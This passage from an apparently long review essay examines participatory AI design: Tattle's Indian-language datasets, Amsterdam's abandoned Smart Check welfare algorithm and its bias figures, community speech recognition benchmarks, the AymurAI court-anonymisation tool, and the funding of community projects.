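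One dataset lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Contributors pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as a job, so Tattle added "profession" to its categories. The other dataset contains 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether language models respond safely. Twenty-three contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, helped write it in six online workshops. They argued that a category called "sex-related crimes" should be about sexual violence instead. A machine translation of an English test would have kept the original category.

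Tattle paid participants 1,800 rupees (about $20) for each 90-minute workshop, roughly ten times the industry rate, and later gave them another 932 rupees per workshop from leftover money. Even if all 23 people had attended every session, these payments would have totalled about $4,200, or $2.10 a prompt, before staff and counselling costs. Tattle nevertheless learned that funders would consider its approach too expensive for larger datasets.

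The contributors didn't all share Tattle's priorities. Some were journalists who had faced physical violence, and one asked why online abuse was "even a problem that we're trying to solve". Most wanted social media companies to use the data, even for free, and thought Tattle should decide the terms. A contributor who had worked with Tattle as a researcher wanted more control over the data. On Bright's definition, the majority's view is the group's standpoint. A defender of achieved standpoints might side with the former researcher instead, which is the kind of choice that worries Bright.

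Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied how such work treats people, and did not measure whether the prompts expose more failures than translated ones would. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by running both sets of prompts on the same models and asking Hindi speakers who wrote neither set to judge the answers.

Advice on participation also lacks evidence that it improves systems. Vethman and colleagues selected 63 of 268 papers and drew 206 recommendations from them, such as sharing ownership of the process with communities and checking whether a panel includes only a group's most privileged members. They tried out the recommendations with 27 people from AI projects at a Dutch research institute, not with affected communities, and did not test whether following them improved a system. Some of the 27 worried that they didn't know enough to begin.

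### An experiment that would settle it

None of these projects compares a system built with affected people to an equally well-funded one built without them. Anthropic trained two comparable models, but it consulted the general public. *STELA* did not train any models.

A proper test could use software that decides who gets a benefit. Researchers would give sixty engineering teams the same data, time and money, and randomly assign them to three groups of twenty. Teams in the first group would spend their extra budget on more engineers, those in the second on professionals such as social workers and welfare lawyers, and those in the third on working with claimants. Equal budgets would help ensure that the teams working with claimants did not do better only because they had more labour. Having twenty teams in each group would make the result depend less on the skill of any one engineer.

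Every system would then judge the same past applications, including 2,000 from people known to be eligible. Investigators would have to establish eligibility through interviews and visits, because the official files may be wrong. If the systems built by engineers alone refused 10 per cent of these people on average, and those built with claimants refused 7 per cent, 60 fewer people would be wrongly refused. The test should also count approvals of people who weren't eligible, since a system could avoid wrongful refusals by approving everyone.

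The same experiment could test whether claimants' judgement should prevail. In half of the teams working with claimants, the engineers would have the last word in a disagreement, and in the other half the claimants would. If both halves did equally well, the case for giving claimants the last word would have to rest on fairness rather than better results. The experiment should be repeated in several communities, because the feminicide alerts worked well for some groups and badly for others.

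Sixty teams would be expensive, but a university department could now manage a smaller version. Current language models can follow a written definition, so claimants, lawyers and engineers could each write instructions for the same model in a week or two. Researchers could then run the model on the same applications with each set of instructions.

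## Does taking part change who decides?

A city can learn a great deal from welfare claimants and still make every decision itself. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation in a programme for poor neighbourhoods, explained the difference in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Officials were using "participation" for almost any contact with residents, so she ranked the kinds of contact by how much power residents got from them. For a city that is buying software to check benefit claims, her eight rungs might look like this, from the bottom up:

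1. Manipulation: the city appoints a few claimants to a committee so that it can put their names on its plan.
2. Therapy: it treats their objections as a fault in them, and offers a course on why algorithms are nothing to fear.
3. Informing: it sends everyone a leaflet.
4. Consultation: it asks for opinions but promises nothing.
5. Placation: it gives claimants seats on an advisory board and keeps the right to ignore the advice.
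6. Partnership: the city and the claimants share decisions under rules that neither can change alone.
7. Delegated power: claimants have a majority or a veto on some matters.
8. Citizen control: claimants run the programme and its budget.

Arnstein called the first two rungs non-participation and the next three tokenism. Her example of therapy was a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. He complained to the local anti-poverty agency, whose board invited him to its childcare classes. *Power to the People?* quotes her view that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

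The ladder measures how much influence people have over a decision, but not how much they should have. Few people, for example, would want passengers to decide what an airport scanner is allowed to miss. Arnstein also acknowledged that both the powerless and the powerful are divided among themselves, so when a neighbourhood reaches the top rung, only its best-organised faction may have gained control.

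### Work, consultation and justice

Many people take part in machine learning without having any say in decisions about it. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation as work". Someone who picks out the traffic lights in a website's security test may be labelling images for a company, and someone who drives with Google Maps open supplies data for its traffic predictions. They are usually unpaid and often don't know they are doing this work. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay those who agree.

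In participation as consultation, designers ask people what they think through short projects such as workshops. In participation as justice, designers work with a community in a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage the second kind, because a company makes money by selling the same product in many places without paying separately for each. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 consulting tenants in one city about its housing software, then sells it to 40 other cities. Consulting tenants there would cost another $2 million, so the firm will be tempted to advertise the first consultation everywhere.

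Participation-washing means consulting people to look legitimate without giving them influence over the result. Cities make this more likely when they require a workshop before granting a permit, because a developer then only has to prove that the workshop took place.

The three categories partly describe how long a relationship lasts and how fair it is, which is separate from who decides. A university could work with a neighbourhood for ten years on excellent terms and still choose every research question. One project can also fall into several categories. The feminicide annotators, for example, did paid work and also changed the list of labels.

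### What reviews of real projects have found

*Power to the People?* distinguishes three purposes for participation: improving a system's performance, improving the process of building it, and exploring together what should be built. Its three cases differ mainly in how much participants could change. The Data Cards Playbook, a set of templates and exercises for documenting datasets, gives people fixed roles and clear tasks. They can make a dataset's description more accurate but have little room to ask what the dataset is for. A well-documented set of face images could still help build a system for tracking refugees. Members of Masakhane, by contrast, voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between roles, and Te Hiku Media could even refuse to share its data with outsiders.

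The paper, whose authors include several Google and DeepMind researchers, also warns that the benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are often gradual and hard to measure. That is fair, but it makes claims of empowerment hard to disprove. Influence is easier to check, by comparing the plan before and after people took part and looking for changes the organisers hadn't wanted.

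*Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviewed research on human-computer interaction against the Design Justice Network's ten principles. Its search of publications from January 2019 to July 2025 found 202 articles, 26 of them about participation, justice and the design of AI systems. In ten of these, researchers and participants mostly exchanged information to guide a design. Five attempted or recommended an equal partnership. Participants rarely came from community-run organisations. The main exception was a coalition of San Diego residents that organised to demand a say over the city's "smart" streetlights.

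Eighteen of the articles focused on the earliest stage, when people decide what problem to solve. That should be the best time to take part, because nobody has written any code yet. But most of the work produced theories, methods or imagined designs rather than working systems. Participants were often free to propose anything because nobody was committed to building it.

The review is a better guide to what academics publish than to what happens in practice. It covers only papers in one publisher's database that use the phrase "participatory AI", and some of the 26 papers are essays that involved no participants. It includes no paper on the feminicide alerts or Te Hiku's speech recogniser, where participants had more influence than usual. Lupetti and colleagues note that activist groups do relevant work that they don't publish in academic venues.

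Delgado and colleagues were also pessimistic in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, after analysing published research and interviewing 12 researchers and practitioners. According to Lupetti and colleagues' summary of the findings, people mostly gave input on particular features of a system and did not make the key decisions about it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to automate welfare checks is unusually well documented (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025) because the city gave journalists its model and ran their tests on data it couldn't legally release. Caseworkers read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit a home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing software, Smart Check, to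 take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The designers chose a model that shows how much each characteristic adds to the score, so staff could explain a result. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a score above 0.56 sent an application to an investigator. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the model had learned from a very unusual group.

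In the autumn of 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and people from interest groups. One long-standing member, Anke van der Vliet, wanted to know whether the software would help or harm her. After two more meetings the Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate, and that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a site that shares research about the city, the Council also objected to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms.

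The city dropped age and some other variables, and carried on. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the whole Council would never have accepted the idea because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right about the outcome, but the Council had given reasons for its position. The city acted on the ones that improved the model and set aside the arguments against having a model at all, which counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder.

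### Bias tests and the pilot

The city first ran the model on recent applications without any consequences for the applicants. Experts rechecked the applications that it flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives these percentages for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7 | 17.7 |
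| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The model treats foreign applicants worse in the first three rows and Dutch applicants worse in the last. The measures conflict as they did in the invented benefits office, since the figures imply that 60 per cent of the foreign applicants in the data deserved investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. The city admitted that deciding what deserved investigation was partly subjective, so these percentages also depend on judgement.

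Officials chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would carry the same burden of wrongful investigation. The choice was humane and easy to defend, but it was also a political decision about whose burden matters. Officials made it long before the elected city council heard of the project in March 2023. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the council was "being informed", not asked to vote.

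To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. For people with non-Western nationalities, cases that had deserved investigation counted for less and those that hadn't counted for more. The team did the opposite for people with Western nationalities. In the test data, applicants with non-Western nationalities had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged, and after the change the two groups were nearly equal. But the gap between parents and other applicants widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a correction for migrants as a group could still leave migrant women worse off.

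In the mid-2023 pilot, the software screened nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the software mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at picking the applications that needed investigating. Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to beat the old method and false alarms fell. Lighthouse's account is more credible because it uses detailed results supplied by the city, while the other includes no figures.

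The apparent bias against women could be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the software wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. If the software treated the sexes alike, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. This helps explain why de Koning said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and why he wanted another 12 months of testing.

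### Who stopped it?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city had required that the software not discriminate, and he couldn't show that it didn't. He also said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm. The childcare benefits scandal had brought down the national government less than three years earlier, and de Zwart had just advised the city and its council to stop. In April 2024 the city council agreed with the decision.

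The Participation Council got the result it wanted about 20 months after asking for it. Its advice may have made the alderman more cautious, but the pilot's results and the fear of another scandal are enough to explain the decision. The city had already gone ahead once against the Council's advice, so it would very probably have kept the model if the model had passed its tests. The Council therefore influenced which variables the model used but had little influence over whether the city used a model at all.

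Stopping the software didn't give claimants what they wanted either. The city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet was not surprised, and said the Council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates would rather have talked about the endless paperwork and benefits that lag behind the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. The city spent roughly €535,000 on Smart Check, and nobody had asked claimants beforehand how they would use the money. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

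### A toolkit for questioning officials

In Washington State, civil rights groups worked on a tool for challenging government algorithms instead of advising on an algorithm. A 2017 Seattle law required city departments to describe their surveillance technology and get the city council's approval for it. Researchers at the University of Washington found that city employees sometimes didn't realise that a technology they were describing relied on machine learning, which made it hard for residents to object to the algorithm.

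The researchers then developed the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, the state's branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, and Densho, which preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans. They drafted materials, tested them with community members and revised them with the partner groups. The toolkit included a flowchart for working out whether a public technology involves surveillance or automated decisions, and questions to ask officials about it.

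Katell and colleagues (2020) reported that the work changed their assumptions. They had expected to explain algorithmic bias, but came to think that talking about bias implies that more accurate data is the remedy and distracts from whether anyone should use the technology. The groups also preferred materials about local systems and laws to a guide that would work anywhere, which supports what Sloane and colleagues say about scale.

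The toolkit's effect on policy is hard to establish. In 2020 the state passed a law that let public agencies use facial recognition under certain conditions, although the ACLU of Washington opposed it. In 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own departments from using the technology. Several groups campaigned for the ban, and nobody has separated the toolkit's contribution from theirs. These groups had staff, members and lawyers before the toolkit existed, so they could have pressed the county without it.

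### Action research in Widnes and Kenya

Funders often want to know the research question before they pay, although action research is supposed to let people help set it. Rempel, Polizzi and Yates (2025), in *Exploring the benefits of participatory action research*, describe a project in Widnes, a town near Liverpool that the British government classed as "left behind". The team recruited 16 residents as community researchers, of whom 14 finished, and trained them in research methods. The residents voted to study well-being in the town through interviews rather than surveys, focus groups or photography. They helped write the questions, talked to more than 200 neighbours in the summer of 2023, and then helped analyse the answers and discuss designs for a local data hub.

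The organisers had already chosen well-being as the subject and decided that the project would lead to a data hub. The residents mostly wanted to learn research skills and improve the town, and they hoped for better housing or a better park. None had joined to change how institutions use data. One resident feared that the findings would end up "on a shelf like a book in [a] library".

Residents said they felt heard and had become more confident, which matters because they had been nervous about approaching strangers. But the interviews ended in September 2023, before anyone could have built the hub or used it to change a service, so the study can't show whether the town gained anything. Rempel and colleagues acknowledge this and the limits of grants: "Funding ends, researchers move on, but community remains." They think government and the community should lead such work.

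In one participatory project in Kenya, rules meant to protect farmers gave a foreign academic legal control of their stories. *The promises and tensions of socio-legal participatory action research* (Canfield, 2025) describes how Canfield worked with a network of farmers' and civil society groups on how digital technology affects small farms. They developed the questions together and won a Dutch grant, which also paid for the network's researchers. But European data protection law restricts sending personal data to countries whose protections the EU hasn't approved, which included Kenya. Before the research began, Canfield's university in the Netherlands therefore insisted on European servers and made him the main controller of the data after the project.

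The farmers weren't very worried about data. Many couldn't afford enough mobile data or credit to become dependent on farming apps, and they preferred to talk about pests, water, markets and seeds. At a two-day workshop in Nairobi, participants proposed recommendations for the final report. Colleagues found these vague and thought some, such as protecting farmers' seeds, had little to do with data. Canfield then had to turn the farmers' concerns into legal proposals, which made his expertise central to the report.

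He thinks this fell short of the ideals of action research. That seems a little harsh, because the participants had asked him to use his legal knowledge, and a group that hires a lawyer doesn't lose control by letting the lawyer draft. The more serious problem is that the seeds seemed out of place in a report about data. If the network had raised its own money, it could have changed the subject of the report.

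### What gives people influence?

| Who took part | Did they help set the goal? | Could they stop the project? | Who held the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | No | No | The city |
| Widnes residents | Only the method | No | University, from a regional grant |
| Kenyan farmers' network | Yes, within a study of digital farming | Probably, by withdrawing | Shared, from a Dutch grant |
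| Feminicide activists | Partly | Probably, by withdrawing | Mostly the researchers |
| Te Hiku Media | Yes | Yes | Te Hiku, largely from state grants |

Five cases are too few to prove anything, and they differ in many other ways, but they suggest that coming in early achieves little without some means of saying no. The Participation Council saw the plan about 18 months before the pilot, early enough to stop it cheaply, but had no formal veto. The feminicide activists had no formal veto either, but the researchers needed their labels and had no use for a tool that activists wouldn't adopt. Amsterdam already had 3,400 old case files and could test its software on people who had to apply for welfare whatever they thought of the software. People who depend on a service therefore have the least informal power over it and most need a formal right to say no.

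Money helps mainly by letting people choose another subject or hire their own expert. Te Hiku's grants show that the money doesn't have to be private, but a grant for one agreed purpose gives less freedom than general funds.

Dutch law already requires an employer to get the consent of the works council, which the staff elect, before it introduces a system for monitoring staff. If the council refuses, the employer has to ask a court for permission. Amsterdam's caseworkers could invoke this requirement against software that monitored them, but the welfare applicants whom Smart Check scored had only a right to give advice.

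An absolute veto for the Participation Council would have been hard to justify, since it would have let 15 unelected people overrule a city government. A right to delay would raise fewer objections. If the Council's letter of March 2022 had obliged the city council to debate the software and vote on it before any further work, elected politicians would have heard about it a year earlier, together with the claimants' reasons for opposing it. They might still have approved the pilot. Such a right would also slow down useful projects, including the one de Zwart suggested for finding people who miss out on welfare, though claimants would have little reason to object to that one.

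## Can community projects last beside very large models?

Amsterdam could stop Smart Check because the city was building it. If officials had bought an assistant based on a general-purpose model, the Participation Council would have become involved after most of the important choices had been made. A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is a very large model that a company trains on broad data and other people adapt to many tasks. Participation is slow and local by comparison. The feminicide project went through three versions of a classifier to serve two small groups.

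Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, describe three ways such work fits badly with commercial AI. Companies develop a system centrally, while participatory projects happen in many separate places. Companies also tend to calculate who the public is. For Collective Constitutional AI, researchers recruited a sample that matched the American population, whereas the feminicide activists had formed their own groups before any researcher approached them. Finally, companies mostly value people's input for its effect on the product, while the participatory tradition values having a say for its own sake.

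Young and colleagues think these tensions can be overcome. Commercial AI spread because companies invested heavily in infrastructure, and participation would need its own infrastructure. This is plausible for the first two tensions, since money could pay for interpreters, meeting places and staff who stay in touch with communities between projects. Money would do less about the third, because a company that wants advice on its product has no need to let anyone veto the product.

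### A layer between the company and the clinic

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that people can achieve only so much by taking part in making a general-purpose model, a limit they call the participatory ceiling. They reviewed public consultations, the ratings of answers that companies use in training, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. Participants could help adjust a model but had almost no say over whether to build it, what data to train it on or where to use it.

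Companies have little incentive to share control of very large models. People also struggle to give useful advice about a product meant for everything. A teacher can say a good deal about a tutoring program in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should put respect before clarity.

Suresh and colleagues propose three layers, named after the parts of a floor. The "foundation" is the general-purpose model. The "subfloor" above it serves one field, such as health care, with shared data, adapted models, audits and rules. Charities, unions or local governments would own most of the subfloor. The "surface" is a particular tool used in a particular place.

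The main example is software that transcribes what a doctor and patient say and drafts a note for the medical record. The software has to handle many accents without introducing medical errors or stereotypes. A single clinic has too few recordings to test whether it does, so patient organisations would pool theirs in the subfloor. A group in a mostly Black community might record African American speech and ask Black midwives which mistakes would be dangerous in maternity care. A group of Asian American immigrants might contribute recordings of other accents and ask for checks on conversations about mental health. Together they would adapt one speech model and audit it for both sets of risks. At the surface, each hospital's patients and staff would decide whether they wanted the software at all.

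The example is hypothetical, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge several problems. It's unclear who would be liable for an error that began in the foundation. A large subfloor could become as remote as the company that supplies the foundation, and the work would fall on people who already have too much to do. Groups that rent the base model also have to repeat their audits whenever the company replaces it. They avoid this if they can download the model and keep it.

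### Speech recognition for 1,600 languages

Speech recognition is a good test of whether communities still need their own systems, because large companies now cover languages they used to ignore. In November 2025, Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a speech recogniser that anyone can download in sizes from 300 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov et al., 2025) reports that the system transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before.

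They measured its character error rate, which works like word error rate but counts letters. The results for the largest model depend heavily on how much transcribed speech there was to train on:

| Transcribed speech | Languages tested | Languages with under 10 per cent character errors |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 |

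A speech recogniser can have a low character error rate and still get many words wrong. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Bambara, which is spoken in Mali. In a seven-word passage, a recogniser made errors in only 5.9 per cent of characters, but it split long compound words in the wrong places, and its word error rate was 85.7 per cent.

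One version of Omnilingual can also try to transcribe a language it wasn't trained on, if a speaker supplies a few recordings with transcripts. Keren and colleagues tested this on 32 languages left out of its training. With ten examples, the character error rate was 14.4 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the better of two ordinary models, which were given no examples. The lower rate would still be poor for subtitles but might be good enough for searching an archive.

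Many of the recordings came from communities. Meta funded local organisations to recruit and pay native speakers of over 300 languages, aiming for ten speakers and ten hours of recordings per language. Speakers answered questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances, and could skip any they disliked. Meta also supported African Next Voices and Mozilla's Common Voice, a volunteer project that over 170 new language communities joined as a result. For the first stage of training, which needs no transcripts, Meta used 4.3 million hours of speech, some of it from a large internal collection.

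Speakers' knowledge mattered. When a second supplier had proficient speakers check samples from 206 languages, the speakers found material labelled as the wrong language in 20 of them.

Meta treated the speakers it commissioned better than OpenAI treated te reo Māori speakers, whose recordings OpenAI took from the web. But Meta's speakers have no guardian like Te Hiku Media to refuse later uses of their recordings, which Meta has published for anyone to download.

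### Do small models serve small communities better?

Diallo and colleagues tested 37 speech recognisers on an hour of Mali's constitution, read aloud in a studio by one man. They conclude that focused work on one language achieves more than scale alone. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, and also tested some models on read speech in six of those languages. The table compares the word error rates, in per cent, of the largest Omnilingual model, as Meta released it, with those of much smaller models that researchers had trained further on the language being tested.

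| Test | Omnilingual, 7 billion parameters | Smaller adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Bambara, read aloud | 62.6 | 48.3 (RobotsMali, 114 million) |
| 19 languages, spontaneous speech | 52.3 | 36.2 (Meta's older MMS, 300 million) |
| 6 languages, read aloud | 31.4 | 48.6 (the same adapted MMS models) |

The Bambara result is weaker evidence for the local model than it appears. The two models had almost the same character error rates, 14.8 per cent for RobotsMali's and 15.1 for Meta's, so much of the difference in word errors probably comes from where they put the spaces. Misplaced spaces still matter to a reader, but a spelling tool might fix some of them. Diallo and colleagues also belong to the groups whose models ranked first, and they say that no system was ready for use, since even the best got nearly half the words wrong.

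RobotsMali, a Malian laboratory, adapted a model from Nvidia, much as Te Hiku built on Mozilla's and Nvidia's work. For most communities, the realistic choice is between using a large company's model as it is and training it further on their own recordings.

Olufemi and colleagues got their best results by giving this further training to a 1.6-billion-parameter version of Omnilingual, which then reached an average word error rate of 31.5 per cent. In Luganda its rate was 11.2 per cent, compared with 31.9 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model as released. In Lingala the adapted models did no better than the best existing model, and in Ikposo even the best system had an error rate of about 69 per cent. The adapted models also did worse than the large one on read speech (last row of the table), so a group has to record the kind of speech it wants to transcribe.

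When Olufemi and colleagues trained one model on all 19 languages instead of a separate model for each, the average error rate rose by only one percentage point. This is encouraging for the subfloor idea, because groups that pool their recordings could share the cost of one model and lose little accuracy.

When models are compared as released, those from large companies do better. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 39 African languages, and Meta's models took the first eleven places. However, nearly all the models came from large laboratories, so the test barely compared them with community systems. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) also found that larger multilingual models did better on everyday African speech.

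In translation, a narrow purpose can make up for a model's small size. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's translation system for 1,600 languages, released in March 2026. Its models of 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or outperformed a general language model of 70 billion at translation. But these models specialise in translation, not in one community's language, and they are still much better at understanding rare languages than at writing them.

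### What a community group can now build

Olufemi and colleagues released over 100 adapted models, some of which need very little equipment. The simpler kind of adapted Omnilingual model transcribes about four times faster than people speak, using 3.2 gigabytes of memory and a single thread of an ordinary processor. At that speed, a radio station could transcribe a 1,000-hour archive on one computer in about ten and a half days, without the recordings leaving the building.

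Community groups can also use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, to prepare the audio files, write the training script and build a website for searching the transcripts. A few years ago, a group would have needed a sympathetic university's help to do this. But RobotsMali and the WaxalNet team both have trained researchers, so although their results show what the released models make possible, they don't show what a tenants' group or radio station could manage alone.

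People still have to supply the recordings. The WaxalNet languages averaged about 120 hours of transcribed speech each. If each hour takes eight hours to transcribe, that is 960 hours of work, or nearly six months for one person working full-time. *LoASR-Bench* (2026), which covers 25 languages, found that error rates were still much higher for languages with under an hour of data. An agent can draft the transcripts, but a speaker of the language will have to correct almost every line where recognition is worst.

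An agent cannot supply trust either. The people who recorded their voices for Te Hiku might not have recorded them for a stranger, even one with good software.

Coding agents should make community projects cheaper to maintain, because they can repair code whose author has left. They couldn't have fixed the outage that stopped the feminicide alerts, since the fault was in an outside news archive. Many agents also run on a company's servers, so a group with sensitive records should have the agent write the program without giving it access to the records.

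### AymurAI in the courts

Since 2021, DataGénero, an Argentine organisation that collects data on gender, has maintained AymurAI, a small tool that removes personal details from court rulings and extracts data about violence. DataGénero's founder, Ivana Feldfeber, wanted to know what happens before a man kills a woman. Court rulings contain a good deal about this, but it is scattered across files with names and addresses that a court can't safely publish. DataGénero therefore worked on the tool with Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires.

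A+ Alliance's *Aymur AI* describes a typical morning for a fictional court employee called Yasmín. She loads the previous day's rulings, and the software proposes replacing each personal detail with a label, such as "address" for the place where the crime happened. She accepts or rejects each proposal and adds anything the software missed. AymurAI also records the types of violence, how often it happened, whether children were present and the social and economic circumstances of the people involved. The data and the anonymised ruling then go into a public database.

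The technique is old and modest. According to IRCAI's *AymurAI*, the tool combines fixed search patterns with named entity recognition, software that picks out things like names, places and dates. The human check is essential because a single missed address could lead a violent man to his former partner. If a ruling contains 20 identifying details and the software has a 98 per cent chance of catching each one, it will catch all 20 in only about two-thirds of such rulings.

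*Latin American women drive change in AI algorithms* (2025) reports that courts in Argentina, Chile and Costa Rica have used AymurAI, and that it holds data from over 10,000 rulings. Accounts of who uses it differ. A+ Alliance, which supported the project, says that all the criminal courts in the city of Buenos Aires use it. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory that last updated its entry in May 2026, names only Court 10 in that city, but also lists a federal court in Oberá, the judiciaries of two Argentine provinces, prosecutors, and the attorney general's office in Costa Rica. The directory lists the project as active, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes it as a pilot.

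Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Patrick McGovern Foundation have helped fund AymurAI. The Canadian centre also sponsored the article with the figure of 10,000 rulings. The courts contribute their employees' time, which probably helps explain why the tool has lasted. A court has to anonymise rulings anyway if it wants to publish them, so the annotation is part of someone's paid work. The software is also open source and runs on local servers, so a court could keep using it if the grants stopped.

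Not every project can take this route. A court has little reason to host a tool that counts killings by the police. AymurAI's database also leaves out violence that never reached a judge, and its daily users are court staff, not the women in the rulings.

### Who pays?

Most community projects depend on grants, and American grants became much less secure in 2025. That April the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, began cancelling grants that it said no longer fitted its priorities, singling out work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Within a few months it had cancelled more than 1,500 grants, originally worth over $1 billion. In June a federal judge in California ordered the government to restore University of California researchers' grants, but the order didn't help researchers elsewhere.

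The total covers all of science, so it doesn't show how much participatory machine learning lost. But the field was at high risk, because a proposal to build software with Black or Indigenous communities would naturally use the words the foundation was searching for. A cancelled grant also harms the community more than the university. A professor can apply for money to study something else, but an activist group that has reorganised its work around a tool may have nobody to maintain it.

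State grants outside the United States run out too, as Te Hiku's soon will, so companies are an obvious alternative. Meta's support helped Common Voice more than double the number of communities taking part, which few public funders could have matched. But Meta paid for open recordings that it could then train on. A community that wanted to keep its recordings closed, as Te Hiku does, would have been less useful to Meta.

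### A feminist AI stack

In October 2026 Aditi Pillai proposed a more ambitious answer in Bot Populi's *From Pipe Dream to Pipelines*. A technology stack is the layers that a system depends on, from electricity and chips up to the program on a phone. Pillai wants a feminist stack for the Global South that includes energy grids, ownership of computing power and cloud services, intellectual property, and international trade law. Trade law matters because some agreements stop governments from requiring companies to keep data in the country.

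Pillai starts with the feminist scholar Alison Adam, who was once asked how a fighter plane designed by a feminist would be different. Adam's first thought was that "feminists do not design fighter planes". But Adam also saw that this answer gives up on politics wherever people can't really refuse a technology, and Pillai thinks most of the world is in that position with AI.

The proposal acknowledges that community projects depend on large companies for new models, which is easy to miss when existing models can be downloaded. RobotsMali can keep the Nvidia model it has, but it can't make Nvidia release the next one. If large companies stopped publishing their models, community systems would slowly fall behind.

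The main weakness of Pillai's proposal is that hardly anyone except a government, or several together, could build all these layers. Public ownership wouldn't make them feminist. India's government runs the identity system and the app that kept food from Renu, and a national computing centre could serve the police as easily as a women's organisation. The proposal would need rules about who may use the computers and who can overrule the ministry in charge.

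A country could spend its whole budget on a data centre and still have no transcribed speech in most of its languages. The speech results suggest paying first for recordings, which improve whatever model comes next, and perhaps for a computer and a few technicians that several communities could share. The country would still depend on foreign models for a while.

Some governments are trying to build their own models. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026) reports that Chile's national AI centre has developed an open-source model for Latin America, meant to counter the bias of an industry centred on the United States. A regional model could give groups like DataGénero something to build on that no American company can withdraw, but these groups would still need a way to influence the centre that makes it.
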